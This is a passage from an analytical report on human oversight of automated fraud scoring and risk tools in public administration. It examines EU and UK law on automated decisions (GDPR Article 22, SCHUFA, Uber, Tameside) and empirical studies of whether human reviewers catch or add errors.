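The Act sets no minimum review time. Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications a week and flags 15% of them. Two handlers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews have 24 minutes for each of the 150 flags. If the office lowers its threshold and flags 30%, they have 12 minutes per flag. The handlers, their training and the software are the same, and Articles 14 and 26 don't settle whether oversight that was adequate before the change is still adequate. The EDPS rightly recommends "appropriate and sufficient time", but this doesn't help the office decide whether 12 minutes is enough.

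The Act doesn't require overseers to catch a set share of errors either. If 60 of the 150 weekly flags are unfounded and the handlers clear 54 of them, they catch 90% of the false alarms, but six innocent people a week, or more than 300 a year, still lose their claims. Whether this counts as "effective" might depend on how quickly they can get their money through an appeal.

The Act also does not specify how many cases people must review. The office could examine a sample of the 850 unflagged claims as well as the flagged ones, which would show whose claims the score flags too rarely. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests that nobody can judge a model's bias from the flagged files alone. The EDPS accepts sampling for large volumes, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. But it warns that reviewers may find an error only after it has done harm,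 and that errors affecting people outside the sample may never be corrected.

Counting how often handlers disagree with the system doesn't show whether their oversight is effective. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The police may have deferred to the software, or it may usually have been right, and someone has to know the correct answers to tell which.

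Lawmakers had a reason to avoid fixed numbers, since Article 14 applies to fraud scores, exam software and medical devices, and no number of minutes would suit all of them. But a provider could work out numbers for its own product by giving experienced handlers past claims with known outcomes, including some false flags, and measuring how many false flags they catch in different amounts of time. The instructions could then state, for example, that handlers caught nine in ten false flags with 25 minutes per file and six in ten with ten minutes. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test, although in VDE's view providers must verify their oversight measures as part of risk management. A benefits office that buys a system before the rules are clearer could ask for the test results in its contract.

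## When does a person's involvement count in law?

The oversight duties for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, but data protection law already does. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". If the benefits office's software refuses a claim by itself, the office needs a specific legal ground, must explain the logic to the claimant, and must let them ask for a person to review the case. If a case handler considers the fraud score and then refuses the claim, those rules don't apply, although ordinary data protection law still does and the AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation.

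A claimant is entitled to human review if nobody read the file, but may not be if a handler glanced at it for 40 seconds. The office therefore has an incentive to add a person to the procedure even if that person does very little, which can leave claimants with fewer rights. To prevent this, courts and regulators look for meaningful human involvement, which means that a person took part in the decision and didn't just approve the machine's result.

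### What Article 22 restricts

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called Article 22 "a prohibition in principle" and held that people don't have to invoke it individually. An office that automates refusals without a permitted ground therefore breaks the law even if no claimant complains.

The GDPR permits solely automated decisions on three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office will nearly always need such a law, because it doesn't award benefits by contract and an applicant who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely.

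Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which lawmakers may authorise automated decisions. But according to the CJEU, the authorising law must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Health records are sensitive data, so an office that uses them to automate decisions on disability benefits also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

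Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. An automatic payment also has legal effects, so an office that pays all its unflagged claims without anyone reading them arguably needs the same legal authorisation, though claimants seem unlikely to sue over it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the article in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act. EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), representing Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes it as a retreat from a general ban. Member states seemed reluctant, and an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

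The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. But talks can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

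The CJEU disagreed. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that this calculation was automated profiling. It also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Since the score played "a determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision.

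The court applied the word "solely" to the calculation, in which no person takes part, and looked at the bank only to see how strongly it relied on the result. So having a bank employee sign at the end doesn't stop the score from counting as a solely automated decision if the employee nearly always follows it.

The court also wanted to close a gap that would have kept OQ from getting the explanation she had a right to. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

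The judgment's weakness is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on what other people do with it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* likewise says that the effect depends mainly on how lenders behave, and that the German court still had to establish what role the score had played. The same score could therefore be a decision when sent to one bank but only information when sent to another, and SCHUFA may not know which.

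### Applying this to the fraud score

Suppose the benefits office flags 150 claims a week and its handlers refuse 145 of them. That looks like "almost all cases", so the score might count as the decision even though a person signed every refusal. If the handlers refuse only 90, the argument that the score is the decision is much weaker. The CJEU did not set a threshold.

As with VioGén, the Spanish police tool, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether people are deferring to the score. The office could find out by giving some handlers the same files without the score or the flag. If they still refuse nearly all of them, they are refusing because of the evidence in the files, whereas a drop to half would mean the flag is causing the refusals.

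The court's broad reading of "decision" in SCHUFA doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved, and it would be strange if an office could avoid Article 22 by bringing the scoring in-house. The office's lawyers might still try to limit the case to its facts, because the court's argument about the gap concerned three parties, while an office that runs its own score also makes the final decision and can find out how the score works.

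The case is much simpler if the office's software puts a payment on hold as soon as a flag appears. If a handler doesn't open the file until three weeks later, nobody took part in the decision to stop the money, and three weeks without income is significant for someone living on benefits. A careful review afterwards may shorten the harm, but it doesn't make the hold a human decision.

### Uber: a review that the judges didn't believe

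Several drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands after it dismissed them for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its staff had investigated them. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court considered the staff's contribution little more than symbolic, and Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

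The appeal ruling helps claimants, who can rarely see what happens inside an office, because an organisation that relies on human review may have to prove that the review was real. A benefits office therefore needs more than a note reading "Reviewed by staff". It should be able to show who looked at a claim, what they examined and why they reached their conclusion.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through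 the app.

Temporarily blocking a driver for suspected fraud is very similar to holding a benefit payment, so offices that automate such holds should take the Uber decision seriously. The decision is less useful for judging how much review is enough, because the authority found no review. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal.

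Uber also says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a compliance training company. Human involvement could matter for new decisions if it is real. The right to challenge is a separate safeguard that comes after an automated decision.

Hennis stresses that the duty falls on whichever organisation decides about the person, so a benefits office can't buy meaningful human involvement from its software vendor. That is right, but since the SCHUFA ruling, a company that sells scores may be making a decision of its own, and a contract that leaves "all decisions" to the customer won't necessarily protect the seller.

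### What the claimant can have explained

The Dutch authority also penalised Uber for not telling drivers that it was making automated decisions about them. Anyone facing such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

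The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

The benefits office could give claimants the same kind of counterfactual that AESIA recommends for overseers, for example that the score would have stayed below the threshold with one change of address instead of two. The claimant could use this to point out an error, since the second "move" might have been a clerk's correction to the flat number. A list of several hundred model weights would be more complete but almost useless to the claimant.

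Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A benefits office should make sure its contract with the vendor lets it obtain this information, because the claimant will ask the office for it.

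### The United Kingdom: automate first, offer safeguards

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament replaced its Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The requirement to provide the new safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026). Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which helps the city's councils use technology, quotes this wording from a briefing on the bill in *Humans in the Loop*.

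Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. That should make it harder to argue that a handler who does little more than confirm a fraud score is meaningfully involved. But the Act doesn't define "meaningful", and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. They could rule out token checks or declare a fairly light check sufficient.

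The bigger change is that a UK organisation no longer needs one of the EU's three grounds to automate most significant decisions. Under Article 22C, it must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, so automating decisions about disability benefits would still be difficult.

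If the office's software wrongly refuses a claim for housing support, the refusal is unlawful in the EU unless a law authorises such decisions. UK data protection law may allow it as long as the claimant receives the safeguards, which puts more of the burden on the claimant to notice the mistake and object. People who are ill or about to lose their home are probably among those least able to do that.

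Even where data protection law allows automation, a public authority may lack the power to automate. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* points out that a body given a power by law must normally exercise it itself, so a court might treat a computer's decision as unlawful delegation.

The Information Commissioner's Office helps define "meaningful" in guidance on AI that predates the new articles. It expects reviewers to play an active part, to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh that recommendation against all the available data and other relevant factors. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, similarly says review should be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". It adds that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and can also be a duty in its own right. An office may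 therefore have to provide human review even when its decisions aren't solely automated.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants much more than this. It recommends a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which the committee published on 14 September, calls the existing law "patchy and confused". No single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and the committee expects some people to be harmed and unable to get redress. It also thinks that AI developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault.

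The government had two months to respond. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. This leaves claimants with the existing law for now.

### Tameside: does the official know enough?

Huq focuses on decisions that Article 22C leaves out. If a handler's involvement is meaningful, the claimant doesn't get the special safeguards, however much the score influenced the result. But an older rule in English administrative law, the duty to inquire from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977), might help.

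A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and dropped a plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not taken those steps. He knew about the threat but hadn't established whether the council could manage reasonably well without the teachers.

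Both parts of the test apply well to the fraud score. The handler has to decide whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit. A score of 81 may show that the claim looks suspicious but reveal very little about entitlement. If the handler could settle the matter by phoning an employer but refuses the claim without doing so, the office may not have taken reasonable steps to inform itself.

Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on a software recommendation should also find out whether the system is suitable and reliable for that use. Having each handler audit the model would make little sense, so the office would have to do this centrally and tell handlers what it found. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, gives local councils a similar warning about systems whose inputs they can't explain.

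But courts apply the duty leniently. The authority decides in the first instance how much to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. It won't intervene just because further inquiries would have been sensible. An office that had read the vendor's test results might well meet the duty, even if a more careful office would have run its own tests.

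Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, therefore doubts that the ordinary standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an agency relies on a system, the more it needs information about the system's reliability to decide rationally. This argument is attractive because judges could adopt it without inventing a new test. Under the existing standard, a court would probably rule against an agency like Michigan's if it had never checked a sample of its fraud findings. But Craig's worry remains where an agency has done some checking but not much.

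The duty also can't protect people from a harsh rule, such as the Dutch "all or nothing" rule on childcare allowances, even if the official is well informed.

### What the office would have to show

| Test | What a court or regulator examines | What happens if the office fails |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly the final decision relies on the score | The decision is unlawful unless one of the three grounds applies |
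| UK Article 22A | Whether a person's part in the decision was meaningful | The office must provide the Article 22C safeguards and respect the limits on sensitive data |
| *Tameside* | Whether the authority could reasonably think it knew enough | A court can set the decision aside |

In practice, the same evidence would help the office under all three. It would need to show that the handler was free to disagree with the score, had other information, and considered that information before the claimant lost any money. A file note reading "Score 81, refused" would be poor evidence. A note reading "Employer confirmed on 3 March that the payslip is forged" would be much better, because the handler could have refused the claim for that reason even without the score.

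The sources disagree about how much weight to give overrides. Hennis wants reviewers to override the system often enough to prove that they can, and the CJEU relied on the fact that banks almost never did. If this became a strict rule, managers might ask for a few overrides a month, however accurate the score is. It's better to treat a very low override rate as a reason to look at the files.

EU and UK law may also differ on an official who reads a file conscientiously but follows an office policy of refusing everyone with a high score. SCHUFA suggests that the score already counts as the decision. A UK court isn't bound by that judgment, which came after the UK left the EU, and it might give more weight to the official's reading of the file. It shouldn't do so if the policy meant that nothing in the file could have changed the result.

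A decision can be unlawful even if a person was meaningfully involved in it. A handler could spend an hour on a self-employed applicant's claim, weigh every document and still give the score some weight because nobody had told them it was unreliable for self-employed people. The handler clearly took part in the decision, but on Huq's argument the applicant might still win under *Tameside*, because the office should have found out about the problem before asking anyone to rely on the score.

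## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Even when a case handler takes a real part in every decision, as data protection law requires, claimants can receive more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone. Review improves accuracy only if handlers correct more mistakes than they add.

### How review can add errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 (5%) wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 40% of the mistakes, so 300 remain. But the reviewer also wrongly reverses 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 mistakes. Claimants end up with 585 wrong decisions instead of 500.

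In general terms, let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the share of cases in which the reviewer missed the machine's error, and the second is the share in which the reviewer reversed a correct result. In the example, these are 3% and 2.85%, for a total of 5.85%. If the reviewer wrongly reversed only 1% of the correct results, the total would be 3.95% and the review would be worth having.

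Review breaks even when corrections equal new mistakes, so *ec* = (1 − *e*)*w*. It lowers the error rate only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a machine that errs in 5% of cases, (1 − *e*)/*e* is 95/5, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a right one.

| Machine's error rate | Break-even ratio of *c* to *w* | Highest tolerable *w* if *c* is 40% |
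|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 27% |

A reviewer working with the same care could reduce total errors when the system is wrong in 20% of cases but increase them when it is wrong in 1%. A reviewer who reversed results at random, say to meet a quota of overrides, would introduce more errors than they corrected whenever the system was right more than half the time.

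Human review can improve accuracy at the benefits office more easily than it first appears, because handlers see only flagged claims. For them, *e* is the share of *flags* that are wrong, which can be far higher than the system's error rate across all claims. If 60 of the 150 weekly flags are unfounded, *e* is 40%. A handler who clears 40% of the unfounded flags then improves accuracy as long as they wrongly clear fewer than about 27% of the justified ones. But handlers can't find fraud in claims the system didn't flag.

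The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an office may not see them that way. Among flagged claims, every error the machine makes is an unfounded suspicion, and every error a handler adds is a payment to someone who wasn't entitled to it. If the office thinks refusing an entitled person is three times as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled, the tolerable *w* triples, from 27% to 80%. So an office could reasonably keep a review that lowers its overall accuracy.

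### How often people follow bad advice

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and control rooms long before officials used AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users of older automated systems overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Both habits lower *c*. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right, and it raises *w*.

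Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead even experienced reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

The experiment closest to a benefits office is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

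To isolate the effect of bad advice, they compared answers to 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion:

| Share of caseworkers' answers that were right | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

The result for easy questions is the most worrying. Caseworkers without help answered three quarters of them correctly, so most of those who followed the wrong suggestion would probably have been right without it.

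The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Across all the questions, those without a chatbot scored 49%, and those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 76%. If the second group had copied the chatbot's answers, they would have scored at least 96%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau".

For the 35 questions, the formula gives a *c* of 18.5% and a *w* of about 27%, so the caseworkers were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion than to replace a correct one with a wrong answer. At those rates, they would improve on the chatbot only if it got more than about 59% of such questions wrong.

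Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical, or less, wouldn't solve this, because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. How accurate they thought their chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it was. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed with it didn't vary significantly with its quality.

Still, the test did not closely resemble careful review. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and participants typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. More than a third failed an attention check. A caseworker with the policy manual open would surely have caught more of the mistakes, though perhaps not when short of time.

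The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, so even small amounts of effort seem to matter. People who liked AI also corrected fewer.

Some evidence suggests that training helps, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did. They did so more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than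 when told that testing was still under way (4.6%).

The researchers suspect that the cadets' military education, which includes AI, made the difference, but say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they got 77% of the aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public. It is also hard to say that the cadets trusted the right advice, because the researchers randomly decided whether each piece of advice was correct, regardless of how much testing they had described. The experiment still suggests that trained staff pay attention to information about a system's reliability, which is useful if that information is true.

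### When people follow the advice they already agree with

A reviewer who overrides the machine fairly often might still do harm if the overrides mostly favour one group. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it matches what one already believes.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, participants judged teachers and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants who thought the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who thought it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped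 minority. Again, whether the advice came from a machine or a person made no significant difference.

Only the third experiment used civil servants, 1,345 of them, and the pattern did not appear among them, so the result for members of the public shouldn't be quoted as a finding about officials. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and thought the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but one experiment can't show how long such alertness lasts.

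Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also count automation bias only when people trust a machine more than they would trust a human adviser. This distinction hardly matters to a claimant, who loses the money when a handler follows a wrong fraud flag, whether or not the handler would have believed a colleague just as readily.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This may help when an experienced officer rightly doubts a strange recommendation, but it also lets a prejudiced officer ignore a fair one.

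The largest European study of the problem, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a mental arithmetic test and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

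About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed the generic, discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality.

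This happened even though the professionals often went against the machine's advice. When the system gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They would have earned more by always following the advice. So recommendations can change who gets a job even if most people who see them think they are making up their own minds. An office shouldn't take frequent disagreement with the machine as proof that its reviewers are filtering out discrimination.

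Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. Their analysis only weakly supports this, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used the fair system, the generic one or none. The study provides much stronger evidence that reviewers fail to stop a system's discrimination than that they selectively follow advice they like.

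### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

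On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments illustrate this well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both:

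| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the formula, *e* was 27% in both tasks, but people raised the error rate to 31% for hotel reviews and cut it to 10% for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the machine is wrong.

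A benefits office that already has handlers and is considering buying a fraud score should look at the average gain over people alone, which is encouraging. The other average is the relevant one for an office that already has a score and wants to know whether its handlers improve on it. Officials often cite the first average when they are defending the claim that handlers improve on the score.

Nearly all the experiments had a person make the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so the poor average applies to that arrangement and doesn't rule out better results from others. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on research that pooled diagnoses from people and AI models, using more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because people and machines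 make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A handler who sees the fraud score before opening the file loses some of that benefit, because the handler's judgment is no longer independent of the score.

The experiments in the meta-analysis also predate most of today's language models. Better models should make the second comparison harder for people, because AI alone will outperform people at more tasks. Gosciak and colleagues found this in a 2025 experiment in which they controlled their chatbot's accuracy. As its accuracy rose above about 80%, the caseworkers increasingly fell behind it.

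### Officials who did catch errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 they began receiving a risk score of 1 to 20, calculated from official records. Staff needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate the highest-risk cases, which were labeled "mandatory screen-in".

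The fault sometimes made the software read information about a family as zero and show staff the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. They sent almost 60% of cases for investigation when the score they saw was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with around 30% of other cases in that range. They investigated about the same share of families who should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Their suspicions were often justified. Among the families they visited with scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were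 too low and 15% of the others.

They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. A wrongly flagged benefit claimant is in the same position as a family labeled by mistake, so the county's weaker result is more relevant to the benefits office.

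De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught errors mainly because they could still hear the call and open the county's records, which correctly showed the missing information. The staff had also learned to do the job before the score existed, and people hired later may not have the same skill.

This kind of error was unusually easy to catch. If the software shows that a family has no history with the authorities and the file lists four earlier reports, a reviewer can see the contradiction. But if a model trained on biased investigations rates families in a certain neighbourhood as higher risk, its inputs may all be correct, and nothing in the file will contradict the score. The researchers could only compare the score that staff saw with the one the model should have produced, so they couldn't tell whether the corrected score was right about the child.

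A randomised trial in child protection addresses part of that gap because it measured what happened to children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases. In some of them, the workers who decide which reports to investigate had access to an algorithm. With the algorithm, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%, and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm led them to concentrate on information it didn't have. In simulations, workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone.

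A trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency also shows the value of what officials know, although nobody there was reviewing an algorithm's output. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) chose at random whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm, because managers had used their discretion to match cases to analysts better than it did.

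### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Researchers debated for years whether such scores were fair before testing how judges used them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believed was the first real-world randomised trial of the scores' effect on judges.

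Judges' mistakes are hard to count because nobody finds out how a jailed person would have behaved if released. A benefits office has a similar problem with claimants who give up after a refusal. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) partly gets around this by using a trial that randomly assigned whether the judge received a recommendation. The recommendations didn't make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. But replacing the judge with the risk score or with a language model gave worse results, so the official seems worth keeping in this case, even though the tool isn't much help.

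Judges don't follow the scores blindly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one experiment followed the recommendation 70% of the time and that several other studies also found frequent overrides. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, apparently because they were better at choosing which extra information to use. The judges who did worse were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although an address is little help in predicting whether someone will misbehave.

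An average across human reviewers may hide that some improve the results and others make them worse. An office with ten handlers could have an acceptable overall *c* and *w* even if three of them cause most of the harm.

Overrides can also consistently disadvantage one group. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for a similar pattern in the laboratory and didn't find it among civil servants. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that race affected staff's willingness to follow the tool in a way that widened existing gaps.

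### Do explanations help?

There is poor evidence that reviewers catch more errors when the system explains itself. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The Dutch police officers trusted recommendations no more with an explanation than without one.

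In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the on-screen explanation listed each applicant's characteristics with the marks the system had given them, so a professional could see a plus next to "male" and a minus next to "female". People still followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

Staff in Allegheny County caught many errors without any explanation of the tool's scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or hurt. If the screen had shown the inputs, somebody might have spotted the zeros and reported the fault. Or staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

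A system can accurately explain how it reached a bad result. A handler who reads "two changes of address in six months" learns why the score is 81 but not whether the claimant is committing fraud. To find that out, the handler needs to check it against other evidence, such as the tenancy agreement. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people check the algorithm's output independently. Both simplistic and very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

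This is why some researchers expect quoting the relevant rule to help reviewers more than explaining the model's reasoning. Gosciak and colleagues are testing whether a chatbot that quotes the policy word for word makes caseworkers more accurate. They warn that caseworkers will need time and motivation to read the quotation.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, although participants trusted and preferred the designs that didn't require this. An office that asks its handlers which design they like best may therefore choose one with which they make more mistakes.

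Explanations given to claimants are a separate matter, because these experiments tested only whether explanations help the person making the decision.

### How closely the experiments resemble casework

Most of the laboratory tasks don't let participants seek more information, which is the first thing a good handler would do. Participants who judged aircraft had 10 seconds or less to look at each one, and the professionals in the hiring experiment couldn't telephone a referee. A handler who doubts a payslip can ring the employer, and the answer can in principle settle the matter whatever the score. The experiments therefore probably understate what a handler with enough time can achieve.

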